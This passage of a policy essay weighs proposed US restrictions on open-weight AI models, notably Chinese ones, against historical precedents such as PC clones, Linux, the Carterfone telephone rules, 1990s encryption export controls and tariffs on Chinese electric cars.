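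Distillation can also transfer more of the expensive work than cloning the BIOS did. Compaq learned from IBM's code which numbers a program would send to the BIOS and what had to happen next, but that was only a small part of designing a computer. A teacher model's answers can pass on to another model skills that the teacher's developer spent heavily to produce. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says a stronger teacher turns part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem, though it adds that distillation doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

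In *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls distillation an industry standard that open and closed developers both use. He objects to tricks that extract information a developer meant to hide, such as a model's step-by-step reasoning, and would call these jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation.

The PC cases offer a precedent for treating the two separately, since officials seized boards with copied code and left clones with original code on sale. Customs officers could count matching instructions, but nobody can inspect Kimi K3 and count the parts that came from Claude. An investigator would have to rely on account records, most of which belong to the company making the complaint.

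### Private claims and government bans

IBM relied mainly on its copyrights and patents, so it had to show that a competitor had used something it owned. Officials could have applied the trade blocklists and security warnings reported in July 2026 to a Chinese model without an AI lab having to prove a claim in court. Soon after those reports, the White House banned Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots to "protect the U.S. AI build-out", according to a Reuters report cited by The Week. A ban on a class of Chinese products was therefore a realistic possibility, while a ban on PC clones never seems to have been.

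Moonshot's licence gives officials another way to restrict its models. They cannot easily stop downloads, but they can forbid American cloud companies to sign contracts with Moonshot. Xu and Graham warn that Moonshot has therefore created a new risk for itself by trying to earn money from hosts. A ban on such contracts would affect the part of the market that most resembles the clone business, but the model files would remain on the internet.

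Nationality also matters more now. Compaq and Columbia were American, and buyers could choose among clones from several countries. The strongest open models are Chinese, and supporters of restrictions point instead to China's record in trade. *De-Mythosing the AI Debates on Regulation* argues that China repeatedly copies foreign products, undercuts the original makers and drives them out of business. On that view, a ban would protect against unfair competition.

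The memory chip market, which Japanese companies largely took over, fits this account better than the PC clone market does. Foreign clone makers also took business from IBM, but buyers still had many sellers to choose from.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, prefers to compare China's models with Huawei's telephone networks. She thinks Chinese companies give away the weights to sell related products and make customers dependent. Clone makers had to earn money on the computers they sold, but Alberto, in *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, suggests that China may accept less revenue from its models if they spread Chinese technical standards. If so, today's low prices might depend on the Chinese government's aims as well as competition, and could end when those aims change. Customers could keep the models they had already downloaded but would need a new supplier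 for better ones.

### Danger to other people

A clone was no more dangerous to third parties than an IBM PC, because a criminal could run the same programs on either. IBM couldn't watch what its customers did with their computers or switch the machines off, so a ban on clones would have prevented no crimes.

A closed laboratory can monitor its customers and withdraw a model, and a developer that has published its weights cannot. For this reason alone, a restriction on open models might do some good that a restriction on clones could not have done. Ignoring other effects, it is worthwhile if

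*H* > *L*,

where *H* is the harm it prevents and *L* is what it costs buyers and everyone else. For clones, *H* was about zero, so any cost at all was too much. The PC history can help someone estimate *L* for open models. It contains no information about *H*.

Two people can agree about every fact in the history of the PC and still disagree about a ban. Suppose both accept, based on that history, that a ban would cost $5 billion a year. One supports the ban, thinking it would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion a year. The other opposes it, thinking attackers would download the model from a foreign website, so that *H* is zero.

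Showing that the closed laboratories have a motive to exaggerate does not strengthen the comparison either. Siegler writes that critics see security as a fig leaf for Anthropic's commercial interest, but adds, "But it’s still a pretty decent sized fig leaf!" IBM also had an interest in stopping clones, but it complained that competitors had taken its property, not that cheap computers would help people kill strangers, so its defeat doesn't help us judge such a claim.

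### What a defender could answer

A defender of the argument could accept most of these differences and reply that some of them strengthen it. IBM could protect itself only with lawsuits, royalties and new designs, and these still cost buyers something. A government ban would protect the closed laboratories more completely, so if IBM's measures raised competitors' costs, a ban should have a larger effect. This is a good reply on prices, provided that few other substitutes remain on sale.

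A defender of the comparison need not worry much about training costs either. Moonshot has already paid to train Kimi K3, and the hosts that sell access to it can compete on price much as clone makers did. Courts in the 1980s punished copying without outlawing compatible computers, and they could now punish fraud in distillation without outlawing cheap models. Sinofsky made a similar argument in *Hardcore Software* in July 2026, calling the attempts at government intervention against distillation "short-sighted".

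The PC clone comparison is harder to defend when it comes to danger. Semafor's *AI is just software* argues that governments cannot stop software at the border and should address the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism by strengthening defences. In *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, Sinofsky says existing laws may already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI. He also objects to restricting a technology before anyone understands it.

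These arguments are reasonable, and Semafor's is strong against a ban that attackers could evade by downloading a model. But neither depends on the comparison with PC clones. To show that defenders can keep up with AI-designed viruses, someone would need evidence about vaccines and DNA screening, which PC prices don't provide.

### The claim that survives

The history of PC clones suggests that if a government takes capable open models away from lawful users, and nothing similar remains on sale, those users will pay more or get less, and the companies that sell closed models will gain. The effect will be largest for routine work, where open and closed models are interchangeable, and smaller while a chip shortage keeps every supplier's price high.

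That supports one part of the charge of protectionism, that such a restriction would have a protective effect. It doesn't show that officials or laboratories want the restriction for that reason, or that the danger they cite is invented.

The prediction counts more against some policies than others. Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would raise prices but barely delay attackers, so it would do very little to prevent misuse. Testing models before publication could be expensive for small developers, but it might stop a dangerous model from spreading at all. Nobody had to test PC clones for risks such as helping someone start a pandemic, so a defender of the comparison would have to show that the test for AI models was unnecessary or badly designed.

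## Other historical comparisons

Opponents of restrictions have compared open-weight models with PC clones, encryption programs, Chinese electric cars and shared software such as Linux. An older dispute, over what Americans could attach to their telephones, is a closer comparison in that the incumbent said its competitors' products were dangerous and officials had to find out whether it was right.

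### Linux and proprietary Unix

The July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who rejected the idea that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. The letter doesn't name the product they displaced. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes an earlier, more specific comparison by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Defending Meta's Llama models, he predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as the free operating system Linux had overtaken commercial versions of Unix.

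Two programmers at AT&T's Bell Labs had a working version of Unix by 1970. AT&T did not know what to do with it and licensed it to universities for $150 to $800, as Kelkar (2026) recounts in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*. Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard later sold their own versions with expensive machines and support contracts. Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds first released in 1991, was free to use, change and share, and it ran on ordinary PCs.

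In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, the blogger peteridah, who used to look after Sun's machines, recalls how Linux took work from Sun. Well into the 1990s, banks and other large institutions did not take Linux seriously. By the early 2000s it was replacing Sun's systems, and Oracle bought Sun in 2009 for about $7.4 billion. He argues that companies such as Google and Amazon, which no longer had to pay for an operating system, gained the most, more than the companies that sold Linux, and that the cloud companies ended up with more power than Sun or IBM ever had.

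This is one man's recollection, and he gives no market figures. Cheap Intel chips also contributed to Sun's decline, as they did to the fall in PC prices. But his account fits what happened to PC profits, which went to Intel and Microsoft instead of the clone makers.

The Open Source Initiative cites research that puts the value of open-source software to its users at $8.8 trillion, based on what companies would have to spend to replace it. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of restricting open-weight models, because if Linux had never existed, most companies would have bought an operating system instead of writing one.

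The United States also never tried to stop businesses from using Linux, so Linux's success shows what shared software can achieve but not what happens when a government restricts it.

### Why weights are harder to improve together

Much of Linux's success came from the way programmers worked on it. Nobel and colleagues doubt that open-weight models can develop in the same way.

A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can usually trace it to particular lines, rewrite them and send the correction to the maintainers. Intel and AMD both contribute the code that makes Linux run well on their chips. If 1,000 companies each spend $10,000 on one useful improvement, each company gets $10 million worth of work.

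Open weights make each of these steps harder. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. The cause may be a large amount of formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders who can't see the data can only guess. They can fine-tune the model to use the word less, but they can't retrain it from scratch without the data. If 1,000 companies each fine-tune a model, they have no reliable way to combine their improvements into one model. When the developer releases a better model, each company has to fine-tune again.

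Programmers can also "fork" open-source software, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. Apple built the system underneath macOS partly from other people's open code. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 in this way, because Meta kept the training data private.

They slightly overstate the difference. Anysphere built its coding model on Kimi K2.5 without Moonshot's data, and a developer can use distillation to pass some of an open model's skills to a model with a different design. But outsiders still depend on the original developer for the next big improvement. Similarly, Google has great influence over how the web develops because it leads the open-source Chromium project, on which Microsoft's Edge and Brave are based. Companies that build on Chinese weights depend in the same way on Chinese laboratories, and on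 Beijing, which could stop those laboratories from publishing.

### Hush-a-Phone and Carterfone

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the long-distance telephone network and most local networks. Its terms of service, known as tariffs, barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied.

The Hush-a-Phone was a cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. At hearings in 1950, AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech and so harmed the person at the other end of the line, according to the online *History of Computer Communications*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, sided with AT&T. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were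 "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its staff, its network or other customers. But AT&T's new tariff still barred devices that connected the network to other equipment. One was the Carterfone, which linked telephone calls to two-way radios so that callers could talk to somebody in a truck or on an oil field. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

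AT&T said it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for making the whole system work. It also warned that makers of outside equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. The Carterfone did no harm, and AT&T already allowed similar equipment of its own. The FCC struck down AT&T's tariff because it prohibited "harmless as well as harmful devices", but allowed the company to set reasonable technical standards.

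In its next tariff, AT&T required customers to connect their own equipment through a protective device from the telephone company, rather than simply publishing standards. The device limited the strength of signals entering the network. The company also insisted on supplying the unit that sent dialling signals. The FCC later recorded critics' complaints that this again barred customers' own units whether or not they were harmful. The commission let the tariff take effect in *“Foreign Attachment” Tariff Revisions* (1968), but Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented.

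A competitor's customers now needed a protective device that only the incumbent could supply. Nearly 100 kinds existed by 1974, and more than a million devices were in use by July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

### Whether the danger to the network was real

The danger was real, although AT&T had a commercial reason to exaggerate it. The FCC asked for an independent study, and the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connections could cause several kinds of harm. A faulty device could send a dangerous voltage down a line while a repair worker was handling the wires with bare hands. An overly strong signal could leak into other people's calls. Faulty dialling could produce wrong numbers and wrong bills.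 Customers who sent computer data had a reason to exceed the signal limits, because a stronger signal reduced their own errors even though it could interfere with other people's calls.

The panel considered AT&T's protective devices acceptable, though it found some of them complicated and only marginally effective. As an alternative, it accepted certification of equipment by an independent body, as long as certified technicians installed and maintained the equipment. It rejected self-certification because makers and users with money at stake would let marginal equipment through.

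Evidence from actual use was less alarming. In 1973 state regulators, who feared that local telephone companies would lose income, publicised a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and said that the equipment had harmed service. Five weeks later the FCC found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The FCC's finding does not prove that direct connection would have been safe, because the tariff required protective devices on most customer equipment.

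A dispute over Phonemate's answering machine shows how both sides could be partly right. The FCC assumed the machine could not harm the network because it ran on four batteries, but it had a design fault that could have caused harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit that Phonemate would build into every machine, so customers no longer needed a separate device.

### How registration opened the market

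In October 1975 the FCC decided to let customers connect equipment directly to the telephone network if it met federal technical standards. The rules and specifications ran to 112 pages and covered four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to telephone equipment, faulty billing and worse service for other people. They did not set standards for sound quality. Manufacturers registered each model, not each unit, and the telephone companies had to register their own equipment too. Anyone who found this too burdensome could still connect through a protective device.

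Telephone companies and state regulators sued. They objected to the cost and worried about household bills, because the companies overcharged for business equipment and extension phones and used the money to keep basic home service cheap. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). It noted that the states could find other ways to subsidise home service and that the FCC had already simplified the rules, saving $250 million by the companies' own estimate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that autumn, more than nine years after the Carterfone decision.

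The FCC considered registration a success. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) says AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made almost all the equipment before the registration rules, and that by 2000 many companies sold telephones at very low prices, along with modems and other new devices. The commission was judging its own programme and gave no price series, and cheaper electronics would have lowered prices anyway. Still, other companies could hardly have sold telephones to AT&T's customers without permission to connect them.

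The rules also had a drawback, because the FCC could not revise them fast enough for new technology and had to grant waivers for some equipment, including early broadband modems. In 2001 it turned the technical standards over to an industry council (*2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment*, Federal Register, 2001).

This history supports testing AI models more than it supports either banning them or leaving them unregulated. The tests would have to measure only danger, cover the incumbents' products, and be run by someone other than the incumbents. The academy's objection to self-certification also applies to the European approach, in which developers evaluate their own models.

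Telephone equipment was much easier to regulate than open-weight models are. Engineers could state a safe signal in exact units, and AT&T could cut off a customer whose equipment caused trouble. The damage from one bad device was usually small, so officials could learn from mistakes. An open-weight model doesn't need to connect to anything its developer controls, and a user can change it after it passes a test. The academy wanted certified technicians because approved equipment could become harmful if the wrong people handled it, but technicians can't supervise every downloaded copy of a model.

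### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption software, the Atlantic Council's comparison, is closer to open weights in that nobody could recall it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, because officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies.

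The main test was key length. An *n*-bit key has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For much of the 1990s companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that could try them all in an hour would need 2<sup>16</sup> hours, or about seven and a half years, to try every 56-bit key.

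Export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption.

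American companies complained that they were losing sales to these products. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. As the wide range suggests, the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, because nobody could observe the sales that companies would have made without the controls.

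The controls probably kept many foreign messages readable for longer, even though foreign products were available, because most people use whatever comes with their software and popular American programs had weak encryption. Someone determined to hide their messages could use PGP. A restriction on open models would likewise mostly affect people who don't look for a substitute.

Courts disagreed about whether the controls violated freedom of speech. One federal judge upheld them in 1996. Another ruled that year that source code was speech, in a suit by Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held in May 1999 that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held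 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. None of these cases settles whether model weights are speech, which Vagle considers unclear.

In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and programmers could publish source code online if they told the government where to find it. But the controls continued to make ordinary users less secure, because some of the weak encryption stayed in use. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on export-grade keys and then break them.

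The comparison with encryption is a strong argument against restrictions that keep lawful companies from selling or using something other people can easily get elsewhere. It is weaker on the danger of the technology itself, because encryption mainly protects its users, including banks and shops, and harms others only by concealing what someone does. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. An AI model might help carry out an attack on a hospital as well as protect against one.

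Near-frontier models are also harder to replace than encryption software was, because only a few companies can train one, whereas a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling future models at their source than they had with encryption, provided the countries where those companies work agree.

### Chinese electric cars

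Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a possible ban on Chinese models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs amount to a ban and have meant higher prices, less choice and less innovation for Americans, while Chinese companies have come to dominate other markets faster.

In 2024 the Biden administration raised the special tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%. For a car that reached an American port at a price of $15,000, the tariff rose from $3,750 to $15,000. The increase very likely kept some prices higher, but Brookings offers no figures, which would be hard to produce because few Chinese electric cars were on sale in the United States beforehand. The claim about other markets is less certain, because Chinese manufacturers had cheap batteries and a huge home market and would probably have expanded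 abroad regardless of US policy.

Officials justified the tariff mainly as a response to Chinese subsidies and unfair trade. They made the security case more directly in a separate Commerce Department rule of January 2025, which bars cars with certain Chinese software starting with the 2027 model year and cars with certain Chinese hardware starting in 2030. Modern cars have cameras, microphones and location tracking, and manufacturers can change their software remotely. The department feared that China could use these features to collect information or interfere with cars on the road. A tariff does little about this, because raising the price of a Chinese car doesn't stop it from collecting information.

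This security argument applies more to a Chinese AI service than to Chinese open weights, because a company that runs Kimi K3 on an isolated computer sends no data to Moonshot. Hidden flaws in the model are still a risk.

The economic argument applies only to restrictions on use, which would take a cheaper product away from lawful buyers, much as the tariff did. A tariff would not work on weights because the files are free, so even a 100% rate would add nothing to the price. The comparison is not evidence about whether testing a model before publication would prevent an attack.

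### What makes a precedent useful

The precedents differ most in four features, which matter more than whether the product was software or hardware or whether the incumbent stood to gain.

| Case | Harm to other people | Undoing a mistake | Substitutes | Test for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Little beyond what other systems allowed | Rarely necessary | Commercial systems | None needed |
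| Telephone attachments | Real but limited | Disconnect the device | Mostly the telephone company's own equipment | Exact electrical limits |
| Encryption | Lost intelligence, hard to measure | Impossible after publication | Hundreds of foreign products | Key length, which said nothing about the user |
| Chinese electric cars | Possible spying or sabotage | Usually possible through recalls or bans on use | Cars from other countries | Origin is easy to check, hidden functions are not |
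| Open-weight models | Small for most models, possibly extreme for some | Impossible after publication | Closed models for buyers, other open models for attackers | Useful for hacking, incomplete for biology |

Linux, like PC clones, added little danger to other people, so it can help estimate only what a restriction on AI models would cost.

When a technology poses some danger, it matters whether officials can correct a mistake. The FCC could have allowed a few faulty telephones onto the network and tightened its standards afterwards, but that approach would not work for model weights that have already been published.

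A restriction does less harm if buyers have good substitutes for the restricted product, but it also achieves less if attackers have good substitutes.

A workable test lets officials restrict the harmful products and leave the others alone, as the Carterfone decision required. The telephone rules are a reasonable guide for an ordinary open-weight model, because it can be tested and cleared for release at modest cost. But none of these precedents is comparable to a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because no telephone attachment could have killed millions of people if an inspector missed something.
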